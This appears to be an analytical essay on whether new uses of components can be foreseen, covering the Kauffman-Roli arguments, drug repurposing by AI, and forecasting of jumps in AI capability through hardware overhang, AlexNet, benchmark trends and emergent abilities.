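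Even when possibilities can't all be listed, people may still be able to recognise many of them or assign probabilities. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no procedure can list all the computer programs that never stop running and nothing else, but programmers recognise many of these programs at a glance, including most of the ones that cause trouble. No list can contain every number between 0 and 1, but if one is picked uniformly at random, the probability that it falls below 0.3 is 0.3.

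Edison's 1878 list of ten uses for the phonograph included music but left out the coin-operated machine. To conclude that important uses are unforeseeable, we would have to show that such lists are especially likely to miss them. The screwdriver argument does not show this, because it does not distinguish important uses from unimportant ones.

### Does "indefinite" mean infinite?

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that nobody can know all of a component's uses beforehand. They allow that the uses might be infinite, but their argument doesn't depend on this.

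Two readings remain. The first is that the number of uses is indefinite because nobody has said what counts as a single use. Opening a tin of blue paint and opening a tin of red paint could count as one use or two. This is true but not very interesting, because a counting rule settles it. Andriani and colleagues' study of medicines used such a rule and counted 430 later uses.

The other reading is that some uses depend on things that don't exist yet, as in the example of 1265. This is a better argument, and it holds however uses are counted. But it makes the list incomplete only relative to a date, since a person in 1900 could have included short circuits.

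### Lists don't need a natural order

The step about order is the weakest, because things can be listed without a natural order, and having one doesn't guarantee that they can be listed. Dictionaries list English words, which have no natural order by meaning. The real numbers between 0 and 1 have a natural order, but no list can contain them all.

One could even mechanically list every use that anyone could describe in, say, a thousand letters, by writing out every string up to that length, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. The list would be finite, and it would include a description of short-circuiting a wire, but also a vast amount of nonsense and many false claims about screwdrivers.

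Kauffman and Roli reply that names for new uses appear only after the uses do, so nobody has the symbols in advance. Taken literally, this seems wrong, since people usually spell new words with old letters. But they also mention Borges's imaginary library, which holds every possible 410-page book, to make the point that a string of letters means something only to a reader with the right experience. A scribe in 1265 could have copied the sentence about the wire without learning anything from it. So the defensible version of incompleteness is that nobody can produce a complete list of uses *that they understand and can tell apart from non-uses*. This is weaker than saying that no list exists, and it is probably true.

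Kauffman and Roli go much further and conclude that set theory, and with it numbers and equations, can't apply to new uses, partly because nobody can prove that two objects have the same uses. But the rule they appeal to is only that two sets are the same if they have the same members. The rule holds whether or not anyone knows what the members are, and mathematicians reason about sets with unknown members all the time.

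### Probability for "something else"

The case against assigning probabilities is more serious. Longo and colleagues compare evolution with a die. A gambler can give each face a probability of one in six because the six outcomes are known and the die is symmetrical. If nobody knows the possible outcomes, they argue, there is no set of outcomes to assign probabilities to.

A forecaster has an obvious way round this, which is to add an entry for everything not on the list. Somebody asked in 2001 what would become the main use of graphics cards outside graphics might have answered:

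| Main use | Probability |
|---|---|
| Scientific simulation | 45% |
| Video processing | 20% |
| Neural networks | 5% |
| Something else | 30% |

These invented figures are coherent and add up to 100%. The forecaster can bet on them, and others can check over many such forecasts whether "something else" happens about as often as predicted.

Past surprises can help to set the size of the reserve. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on Turing's wartime work, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before:

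chance of something new ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total observations

If 200 people each report an odd use for a screwdriver and 30 of the uses appear only once, the chance that the next report will contain a new use is about 15%. This estimate holds only if the next report is made under much the same conditions as the first 200. It would no longer hold after a change such as the invention of electric wiring, and Kauffman's objection applies to changes of this kind.

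The reserve also loses a good deal of information. Evidence normally changes the odds between two possibilities according to how well each of them predicts it:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence under A ÷ chance of the evidence under B)

If B is "something else", nobody can work out how likely the evidence would be under it. Suppose that shops suddenly run out of graphics cards. Neural networks might explain the shortage, but so might many uses that aren't on the list. If somebody thinks of one, such as mining a digital currency, there is no rule for how much of the 30% probability given to "something else" it should receive. Manufacturers also can't design a product, and regulators can't write a rule, for a use described only as "other". Roli and colleagues make a related point about the engine block. A program that keeps updating its estimate of how well the block works as a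 paperweight will never discover that it can also crack coconuts.

Kauffman and Roli consider the objection that a rough theory would be good enough. They answer that nobody can estimate the error without knowing the full range of outcomes, so any prediction is a guess, though "possibly informed". This concedes quite a lot, because forecasters offer informed guesses, and a record of past guesses gives some idea of the error.

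Kauffman has himself studied novelty statistically, in a 2020 model with Mike Steel and Wim Hordijk in which existing things combine to make new ones. If only pairs combined and 1% of pairs gave something useful, ten things would form 45 pairs and yield about 0.45 new things, while a hundred would form 4,950 pairs and yield about 50. The model estimates how fast new things appear, but not what they will be. In *Beyond the Newtonian Paradigm*, Kauffman and Roli also give up on deducing how evolution will unfold, but they propose a "statistical mechanics of emergence". The claim of "no probabilities" therefore holds best for particular, undescribed uses over long periods, and can't rule out statistics altogether.

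### What a physical description rules out

A chip's specifications limit what it can do. Nvidia's GeForce 3, released in 2001, had 64 MB of memory. AlexNet's 60 million weights take up 240 MB at four bytes each, so the card couldn't have held the network. Training it became practical only after later cards had improved greatly. Peak arithmetic speed is also a limit, because a chip can't perform more operations per second than its circuits allow.

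For a digital chip, one can even describe every possible calculation of a given size. A circuit with three on-or-off inputs has 8 possible settings, and a yes-or-no answer for each gives 2⁸ = 256 different functions, few enough for anyone to write down. With ten inputs, the list is still finite and has an obvious order, but it contains 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, a number with 309 digits, and is far too long to write.

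Kauffman and Roli give a similar example. A protein of 200 amino acids, each of 20 types, has about 10²⁶⁰ possible forms, and they say that the universe would need 10³⁷ times its present age to make each one once, though their own inputs give about 10¹²⁰ times. They use the example to explain why history matters in biology, but it also shows that a set can be too large to write out and still easy to describe completely. In *Economic Opportunity and Evolution*, Felin, Kauffman and colleagues (2014) distinguish the size of a set from the difficulty of describing it. They criticize business scholars for treating opportunity as a search through an enormous but known landscape, when the real problem is the "frame problem", the difficulty of saying in advance what is relevant.

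A complete catalogue of a chip's calculations would not solve the frame problem, because it would not list what those calculations could be used for. The same matrix multiplication can find text in a picture or help locate oil, and no one can tell from the chip which of these people will want. According to Andriani and colleagues, Kauffman argued in 2000 that an artefact's functions depend on the product, its users and its surroundings together. A graphics card also has properties unrelated to calculation, such as the heat it gives off, which some owners have used to warm a room.

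An engineer can therefore often tell from the specification whether the chip is fast enough for a proposed use, but it is much harder to work out from it what the chip could be used for.

### Starting from the problem

People who need something can start with their problem and look for anything that solves it, without going through all the uses of a part. The IKEA study found that hackers who began this way changed a product's function more often. *The Emergence of Novel Product Uses* describes the movement sensors that the chip company STMicroelectronics developed in the late 1970s for computers, cars and home appliances. Their breakthrough use came in 2006, in the controller of Nintendo's Wii games console. Nintendo only had to want a controller that responded to movement to arrive at a use that STMicroelectronics would have had to think of among countless others.

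The same study cites a comparison of 64 modifications to scientific instruments. Half of the modifications developed by users added a new function, compared with fewer than 10% of those developed by manufacturers. A manufacturer's failure to foresee a use is therefore poor evidence that nobody could have foreseen it.

### From screwdrivers to artificial intelligence

Roli and colleagues use the argument to claim that no ordinary computer program can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the broad and flexible ability that people have. They say a program works with categories that somebody has fixed beforehand, so it can only recombine them, like a child with a box of Lego. If the child also had sticky tape and a cutter, nobody could list everything the child might make.

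They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight. By moving about at random, the robot might discover that the block is hard and has sharp corners. But it wouldn't know that these properties matter for opening the coconut, or that pushing the block to the left doesn't, and it would have no partial successes to guide it.

The lack of a complete list doesn't imply that no program can find a new use, because people find new uses without one. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could work out how to break coconuts with the block, given that the block has hard corners, that such corners break breakable things and that coconuts are breakable. In 2023, when researchers asked Google DeepMind's RT-2 for something to hammer a nail with, it chose a rock, although nobody had trained it on robot movements for hammering with rocks.

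Roli and colleagues could reply that RT-2 had learned about rocks and hammers from people's text and pictures, so the use was already in its categories. They say that in machine learning generally, training sets the categories implicitly and the designers choose what counts as success. But if every use a program finds counts as one it implicitly had, no experiment could contradict them. A person who cracks a coconut on an engine block also relies on earlier experience of hard things.

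The remaining claim is about goals. Roli and colleagues hold that only organisms want anything, because they have to keep themselves alive, and that nothing is relevant to a system without wants. Jaeger develops this argument in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), and in Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026) he still considers judging relevance a basic difference between organisms and AI. The claim may be true, but it's a separate premise that the screwdriver example doesn't support.

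Others start from the opposite assumption. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance*, a review of robotics, presumes that insights into new uses "must be computable" from memory. A commenter in *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, disputes the statement that AI systems lack an internal history, arguing that a language model's weights record its training. Neither claim proves that programs can do everything people can, but Roli and colleagues would have to rule out both.

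### Predicting new uses for old drugs

Computers already predict new uses for drugs. TxGNN, which Kexin Huang, Marinka Zitnik and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, covers 17,080 diseases and 7,957 drugs. It starts from a large network of recorded facts, such as which protein a drug acts on and which genes are involved in a disease. A neural network learns a list of numbers for each drug and disease from its neighbours in the network of facts, then scores how well a drug and a disease match. For a disease with no treatment, TxGNN uses information from similar diseases.

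To test this, Huang and colleagues hid all the known treatments for some diseases. TxGNN was 49% more accurate at recovering them than the best of eight earlier methods. Many of its new suggestions also agreed with off-label prescriptions at a large New York hospital system, which is encouraging but means that doctors had already thought of those uses.

Related systems do more than match records. In February 2025, a University of Pennsylvania team described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* a man with a severe form of Castleman disease, a rare immune disorder, who had run out of treatments. A program had ranked adalimumab, an arthritis drug, first among about 4,000 drugs for his disease. He took it and was still in remission almost two years later. One case can't show how often such predictions succeed, and the doctors also had laboratory evidence for the drug.

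That May, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that its AI system Robin had proposed ripasudil, a Japanese glaucoma drug, as a treatment for dry macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. In laboratory tests run by people, the drug helped retinal cells clear away debris, but these tests did not show whether it helps patients.

These results count against the broadest form of the no-foresight claim. They don't settle the open case, where the possible uses aren't listed in advance, because medicine already has such a list. TxGNN's drugs and diseases form about 136 million pairs, which include every use the model can predict, and the hard part is ranking them. Andriani and colleagues knew of no other industry with such a catalogue of its products' functions.

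Such a system can't find a use outside its catalogue. In 1999, the *BMJ* reported that a little Viagra in a vase keeps cut flowers upright for up to a week longer. Wilting in cut flowers isn't a disease, so this use isn't among the 136 million pairs. Someone would have to think of flowers before adding them to the catalogue.

### Uses for a tin can

Language models don't need a catalogue of this kind. Psychologists have a test that seems suited to this question, the alternative uses test, which J. P. Guilford developed in the 1960s. People name as many unusual uses as they can for an ordinary object, and judges rate the answers.

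In 2022, Claire Stevenson and colleagues asked students and the language model GPT-3 to think of creative uses for a book, a fork and a tin can. The students' ideas were more original but less useful than the model's. A year later, Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave 256 people and three chatbots, including one that ran on GPT-4, the same kind of task with a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots scored higher on average, but the best human answers matched or beat theirs. Newer models may do better.

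A high score shows that a program can produce uses that nobody programmed into it individually, which counts against the claim that algorithms can't improvise. But the test is limited as evidence about technology. The objects are familiar, and people have written down thousands of uses for them that may be in a model's training data. Judges rate the ideas without trying them, and the test doesn't measure which uses will matter in ten years. In 2023, Yufei Tian and colleagues gave language models more than 1,600 practical problems to solve with whatever objects were at hand, and the models often proposed physically impossible steps.

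A harder test would use a part released after the model's training ended, then compare the model's suggestions with how people later used the part.

### A graphics card in 2001

Which later uses of graphics chips could someone in 2001 have listed, given the full specifications of a GeForce 3 and a good library?

| Later use | What a reader could have known in 2001 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
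| Multiplying matrices | Larsen and McAllister did it that year | Precision |
| Running small neural networks | Bohn had trained one on graphics hardware in 1998 | Programmable pixel stages with floating-point numbers |
| Recognising photographs | Convolutional networks could already read cheques | Large labelled collections, and evidence that bigger networks would work |
| Mining a digital currency | In 1998, Wei Dai had proposed money that people create by solving computing problems | A working currency |
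| Running chatbots | In 2000, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues presented a neural network that predicts the next word | The transformer, and far more text and computing power |

Someone could have listed each of these uses in advance, at least in outline. The necessary knowledge was available, although probably nobody had read all of the relevant work. The ideas came from fields unrelated to graphics, and the card's specification would have added little beyond the fact that it did simple arithmetic quickly and in parallel.

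Whether future uses can be listed in advance depends on how specific the entries must be. "Parallel arithmetic" would have been a safe prediction because it covers all five rows, but it gives no reason to prefer one over another. No one could have written "mining Ethereum" with any understanding, because Ethereum didn't exist until 2015. "Solving puzzles to create digital money" is more specific than the first and less specific than the second, and a reader of Dai's proposal could have written it. Kauffman is right about the narrowest descriptions but not the broadest, and most of what a planner would want to know lies between them.

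The table was also compiled with hindsight. Dai's proposal is easy to find for someone who already knows about cryptocurrency, but a list drawn up in 2001 would have contained hundreds of other uses that never developed. Neural networks would have been one entry among many, and several years later Nvidia still saw them as one possible use among many.

One could remove some of the hindsight by training a language model only on text from before 2002, then giving it the card's specifications and asking for possible uses. If the uses in the five rows appeared near the top of its list, the important uses were foreseeable from what people had already written. If they appeared far down a list of ten thousand suggestions, the list could have been written in advance but would have been little help to anyone choosing what to build.

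## Does repurposing make jumps in AI capability hard to foresee?

The second general claim about repurposing is that it makes the speed of improvement harder to forecast. Someone listing future uses for graphics processors in 2001 might have included neural networks without knowing how quickly they would improve.

A new method usually improves only as fast as engineers can develop and manufacture the hardware it needs. If another market has already paid for that hardware to be made in large numbers, the method can use it at once. Performance may then rise much faster than a trend fitted to the old hardware would suggest. The CUDA-capable chips in gamers' computers were an example of such hardware.

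To foresee such a jump, a forecaster has to predict whether anyone will put the part to the new use, when they will do it, and how much performance will rise. Knowing one of these isn't enough to work out the others. After the 2005 experiments with neural networks, a forecaster could answer the first question but not the other two.

### Hardware overhang

People who study AI forecasting call the unused stock a hardware overhang. *Hardware overhang*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. A great many such systems could then exist soon after the first one appears. Other writers use the term for the computing power that would build up if governments paused AI development while chips kept improving. In both cases, a new method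 or a change of policy suddenly lets AI developers use computing power that already exists.

One way to express the size of a speed-up is as years of ordinary progress in hardware. If computing power doubles every two years, then:

years of progress = 2 × log₂(speed-up)

If speed doubles every two years, a fourfold speed-up is equivalent to four years of progress. The equivalent number of years for graphics chips depends on which published speed-up one accepts. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) reported speed-ups of 12 to 72 times for one kind of network and about 10 times for another. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues at Intel, 2010) found an average speed-up of 2.5 times.

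| Comparison | Speed-up | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 calculations (Lee and colleagues) | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Two-layer network, against a Pentium 4 (Steinkraus and colleagues) | Over 3 | Over 3 |
| Matrix multiplication only (Lee and colleagues) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Network divided into overlapping patches (Raina and colleagues) | 10 | 6.6 |
| Largest fully connected layer (Raina and colleagues) | 72 | 12.3 |
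| Convolutions only (Krizhevsky) | 125 | 13.9 |

The difference between 2.5 and 72 is puzzling because both teams timed the same model of card, the GTX 280, and Raina's team also used a tuned matrix library on its processor. The published timings may explain it. The largest layer that Raina and colleagues trained had 45 million weights, and their method needs about ten operations per weight for each example. The card processed a million examples in 29 minutes, or about 260 billion operations a second, which is reasonably close to the 364 billion that Lee and colleagues measured for matrix multiplication.

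Raina's dual-core processor took more than a day to do the same work, so it performed at most 5 billion operations a second. Intel's four-core chip reached 94 billion, or 47 billion per two cores. The older processor was probably running far below the speed it could reach, despite the tuned library. If it had come close to the Intel chip's speed per core, the card would have been only five or six times faster than it, which equals about five years of progress.

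Intel's figure may be too low because, as a blogger called mrb objected, the graphics card was two years old while the processor was recent. A card twice as fast would add one doubling, or two years. The type of network also matters, since *Performance and Scalability of GPU-Based Convolutional Neural Networks* reports gains of 2 to 24 times depending on the layout. Three to five years is a reasonable estimate for well-written code around 2010, and 12 years is too high.

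The size of an overhang also depends on the method that uses the hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that Stockfish, a modern chess program, could play on a 1994 PC chip at the level of Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat the world champion in 1997. Hardware good enough to beat the champion was therefore already on sale, and only the software was missing. But chess programs built on neural networks lose more of their strength on slow machines, so the overhang is smaller for them. The article estimates that better algorithms helped chess programs as much as a hundredfold increase in computing power, or ten years of hardware progress. This assumes that computing power doubles every 18 months. If it doubled every two years, the gain would be worth 13 years.

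### How big was the jump in 2012?

Years of hardware progress don't translate directly into years of better results. AI Impacts measures jumps in performance itself, by how much earlier a result arrived than the previous trend would have predicted:

size of jump = (progress made ÷ previous yearly rate) − years elapsed

In the first ImageNet contest, in 2010, the best program had an error rate of 28.2% (AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification*). The best in 2011 had 25.8%. In 2012, AlexNet reached 16.4% using only the contest's own training images, and 15.3% with extra ones. Even without the extra images, the error rate fell by 9.4 percentage points that year, compared with 2.4 the year before. At the earlier rate, a fall of 9.4 points would have taken about 3.9 years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of that rate.

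A straight line is a poor model for error rates, because going from 50% to 49% is much easier than going from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore also used the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate, which gave jumps of four and six years. Both of these jumps, and the one from the straight line, are below ten years, the smallest jump that the project counts as a substantial discontinuity.

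This result is fragile because the earlier trend is based on only two points. The last column of the table shows the result if the 2011 winner had done slightly worse.

| Measure | AlexNet's jump, in years | Jump if the 2011 error rate had been 27% |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3 | 8 |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 4 | 10 |
| Reciprocal of the error rate | 6 | 14 |

A difference of 1.2 percentage points in one year's contest results would have put AlexNet at or above the ten-year threshold on two of the three measures. AlexNet was clearly ahead of schedule, but how far ahead is uncertain.

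### Jumps in other technologies

AlexNet was one case in a larger study, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020. The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced in a sudden jump, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, and completed case studies in 21 areas, covering 38 trends. They called a jump "large" if it equaled at least 100 years of earlier progress, and "robust" if it looked to them like a clear break from a well-established trend.

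| Type of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 88 | 20 |
| Large | 39 | 15 |
| Robust | 20 | 16 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 |

These counts are a loose upper limit on how common jumps are, because the researchers chose trends that they expected to contain some. Sixteen of the trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of the largest ship, and these contained 73 of the 88 jumps. Six others, which tracked something closer to a product's purpose, such as the cotton one person could clean in a day, contained two jumps, neither large. The playing strength of the best chess program never jumped by ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018.

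At least one of the large jumps came from a repurposed machine. In 1919, a First World War bomber made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, which put the speed of passenger travel more than a century ahead of its trend.

Jet-powered cars are a closer parallel to the graphics chip. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search of several hundred graphs for a technology that stalled for outside reasons while its main component kept improving, and then caught up. The land speed record was the nearest match. Progress almost stopped in 1939 because of the war, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds then rose very quickly for two years.

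Even so, the land speed record didn't quite catch up with its pre-war trend. The first jet car was also a smaller break from past progress than the speedup that followed, when the record went from rising 1.8 miles per hour a year to rising 164. AI Impacts suggests that somebody would have put a jet engine in a car sooner if the record had mattered more, which would have made progress smoother. This explanation may fit graphics chips less well, since image recognition was commercially valuable and researchers still took years to exploit the chips fully.

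### Warnings before AlexNet

People who followed the research on graphics chips had several years' notice that large image-recognition networks were becoming practical. In 2010, Dominik Scherer, Hannes Schulz and Sven Behnke reported in *Accelerating large-scale convolutional neural networks with parallel graphics multiprocessors* that a graphics card made training about 100 times faster, and concluded that such networks could now learn from high-resolution photographs. AlexNet did this two years later.

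The same research was less useful for predicting accuracy. The convolutional network that Krizhevsky trained on small photographs in 2009 was right 58% of the time, while his best result with other methods was about 65%. Anyone who compared only those scores would have expected convolutional networks to remain less accurate.

The training time was a better clue. His network had a single convolutional layer and took 20 minutes to train, so there was room for a much larger one. Three years later, AlexNet trained on two faster cards for five to six days, which is about 800 times as many card-hours.

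A forecaster would also have had to notice ImageNet's data. Fei-Fei Li, who led the work on ImageNet, later recalled that before it "people did not believe in data" (Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*). ImageNet attracted little attention for its first couple of years. Information about the chips, networks and photographs was public by 2010, but few people were following all three, and even they would have had little basis for predicting that the error rate would drop nine percentage points in 2012.

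### A steady index and a sudden score

Recent AI progress looks smooth or sudden depending on the measure. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one score. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of the models tested on it. Globaia, a website that charts the index, explains that the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch updates the index.

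Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. In a later analysis, it found a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. These were the first reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year.

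The first reasoning models were a small jump by AI Impacts' method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 130.0 in June 2024, and the old trend of 8 points a year would have given about 131.8 by 12 September. Instead, o1-mini scored 136.6, which put it 4.8 points, or seven months, ahead of the trend. The change in the rate of progress mattered more, as it had with jet cars. By June 2026 the old trend would have reached about 145, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, more than two years ahead of that trend.

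This acceleration is the best candidate for an effect of repurposing in recent AI. Reinforcement learning had succeeded in games before developers applied it to written reasoning, which they could do on chips they already had. But the designers of reinforcement learning had always meant it for any problem with rewards, and developers were also spending far more on training in the same years. Epoch AI notes only that the acceleration roughly coincides with reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

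Progress on ARC-AGI-3 looks very different. This ARC Prize Foundation benchmark consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI model scored about 0.5% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. The table shows three ARC-AGI-3 results beside the same models' scores on Epoch's index.

| Model | Release | ARC-AGI-3 | Epoch's index |
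|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.5% | 155.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | 161.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 167 |

Between the two Claude models, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose sixtyfold while the index rose by 6.6 points, close to the 6.5 it would have gained at 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra was only about a point above the trend in record scores. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 therefore happened while progress on the index was almost ordinary.

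The two results are compatible because benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve. If a model's ability grows in equal steps, its scores might be 0.7%, 5%, 27%, 73% and 95%. Someone who saw only the first two would have little idea that later scores would rise so sharply, even though the model's ability was growing steadily.

The score also depends on the test conditions. Astra's 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model has available during a long task. Neither score shows what had changed inside the model, so there is no good evidence that a part borrowed from another field caused the jump.

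A second jump based on gaming chips is now unlikely. Nvidia sells 13 times as much to data centres as to all its other customers. Even if the other chips did five times as much arithmetic per dollar, using all of them for AI would add only 38% to the computing power that the data centres buy. That is less than a year's growth if computing power doubles every two years. Gamers' older cards would add more, but they are scattered across millions of homes. A new method that runs on chips already in AI data centres is a more plausible source of a jump, because the chips would not need new owners.

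### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Large language models have also surprised people without any new hardware or method. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly and predictably as the model grows, while particular skills can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while a version with 13 billion got 8% and one with 175 billion got 80%. OpenAI had trained them to predict text, so addition was also a use that nobody had designed them for.

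Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in the same year. They called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If an answer has ten symbols and a model gets each one right independently with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

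| Chance of getting one symbol right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second seems to take off. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, the larger models' improvement looked gradual. On a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match.

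This shows that a forecaster could often have seen progress earlier by using a finer measure. The jump still matters, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and someone who needs correct sums will find the model useless at one size and useful at the next. Finer measures also don't explain every jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that, even under smoother scoring, some abilities stayed at the level of guessing until a model's text-prediction error fell below a certain point.

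Other researchers have tried to predict when an ability will appear. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task and found that the ability then emerged at a smaller model size. By measuring how much the extra training lowered this size, they could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. If developers quadruple the computing power of their training runs every year, the method gives about a year's warning.

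### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of predictions, has directly measured how well people foresee AI progress. In 2022 it ran a forecasting tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier questions about world events. In 2025 it checked their answers to four questions about AI. The table shows the average probability each group had given to what happened.

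| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (contest mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts. Four questions are a small sample, and they aren't independent, since better reasoning raises scores on all of them. But in 2026 the institute judged from recent benchmark results that the median expert on a newer panel was also substantially underestimating progress.

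Repurposed hardware doesn't explain these errors. By 2022, graphics processors had been standard for training neural networks for about ten years, as everyone in the tournament could have known. The forecasters underestimated how far developers would get with more computing power and better training on familiar hardware. AI progress can therefore be hard to foresee even when no component has been newly repurposed.

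### Separating the explanations

More spending, better training methods and the choice of measure can each produce what looks like an effect of repurposing. Spending is the easiest to check. Epoch AI combines its index with estimates of the computing power behind each model to work out how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better software. A jump that disappears when performance is plotted against computing power probably came from more spending, while a better method is the more likely cause of one that remains.

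This check would give a mixed result for AlexNet. The network used far more computing power than earlier entries, and cheap gaming cards made that affordable, so repurposing partly explains its success. It also needed ImageNet's labelled photographs and several improvements in training. For the acceleration of 2024, better training and higher spending are both plausible causes, and published figures don't clearly show how much each contributed. For ARC-AGI-3, the S-shaped curve explains much of the apparent suddenness.

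### Signs to look for

The earliest sign of a jump from repurposed hardware would be a mass-market part that does a job much faster per dollar than the part people currently use, when both run well-written code. A forecaster in 2010 could have estimated that this speed advantage equaled three to five years of progress. Relying on the advantage alone would produce many false alarms, because graphics chips also suited many calculations that never transformed Nvidia's business.

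A stronger sign would be several independent groups using the unaltered part and finding that results keep improving as they scale up. This was beginning to happen with neural networks by 2011. Faster growth is also a warning, since AI Impacts found that jumps in technology are more likely after growth accelerates than after a pause.

Some of these signs take time to detect. Individual scores on Epoch's index are uncertain by about three points either way, so when the pace rose from 8 to 15 points a year, the difference would have taken about five months to exceed that margin. The ImageNet contest produced only one result a year, so people who relied on it had no scores between the 25.8% of 2011 and AlexNet's.
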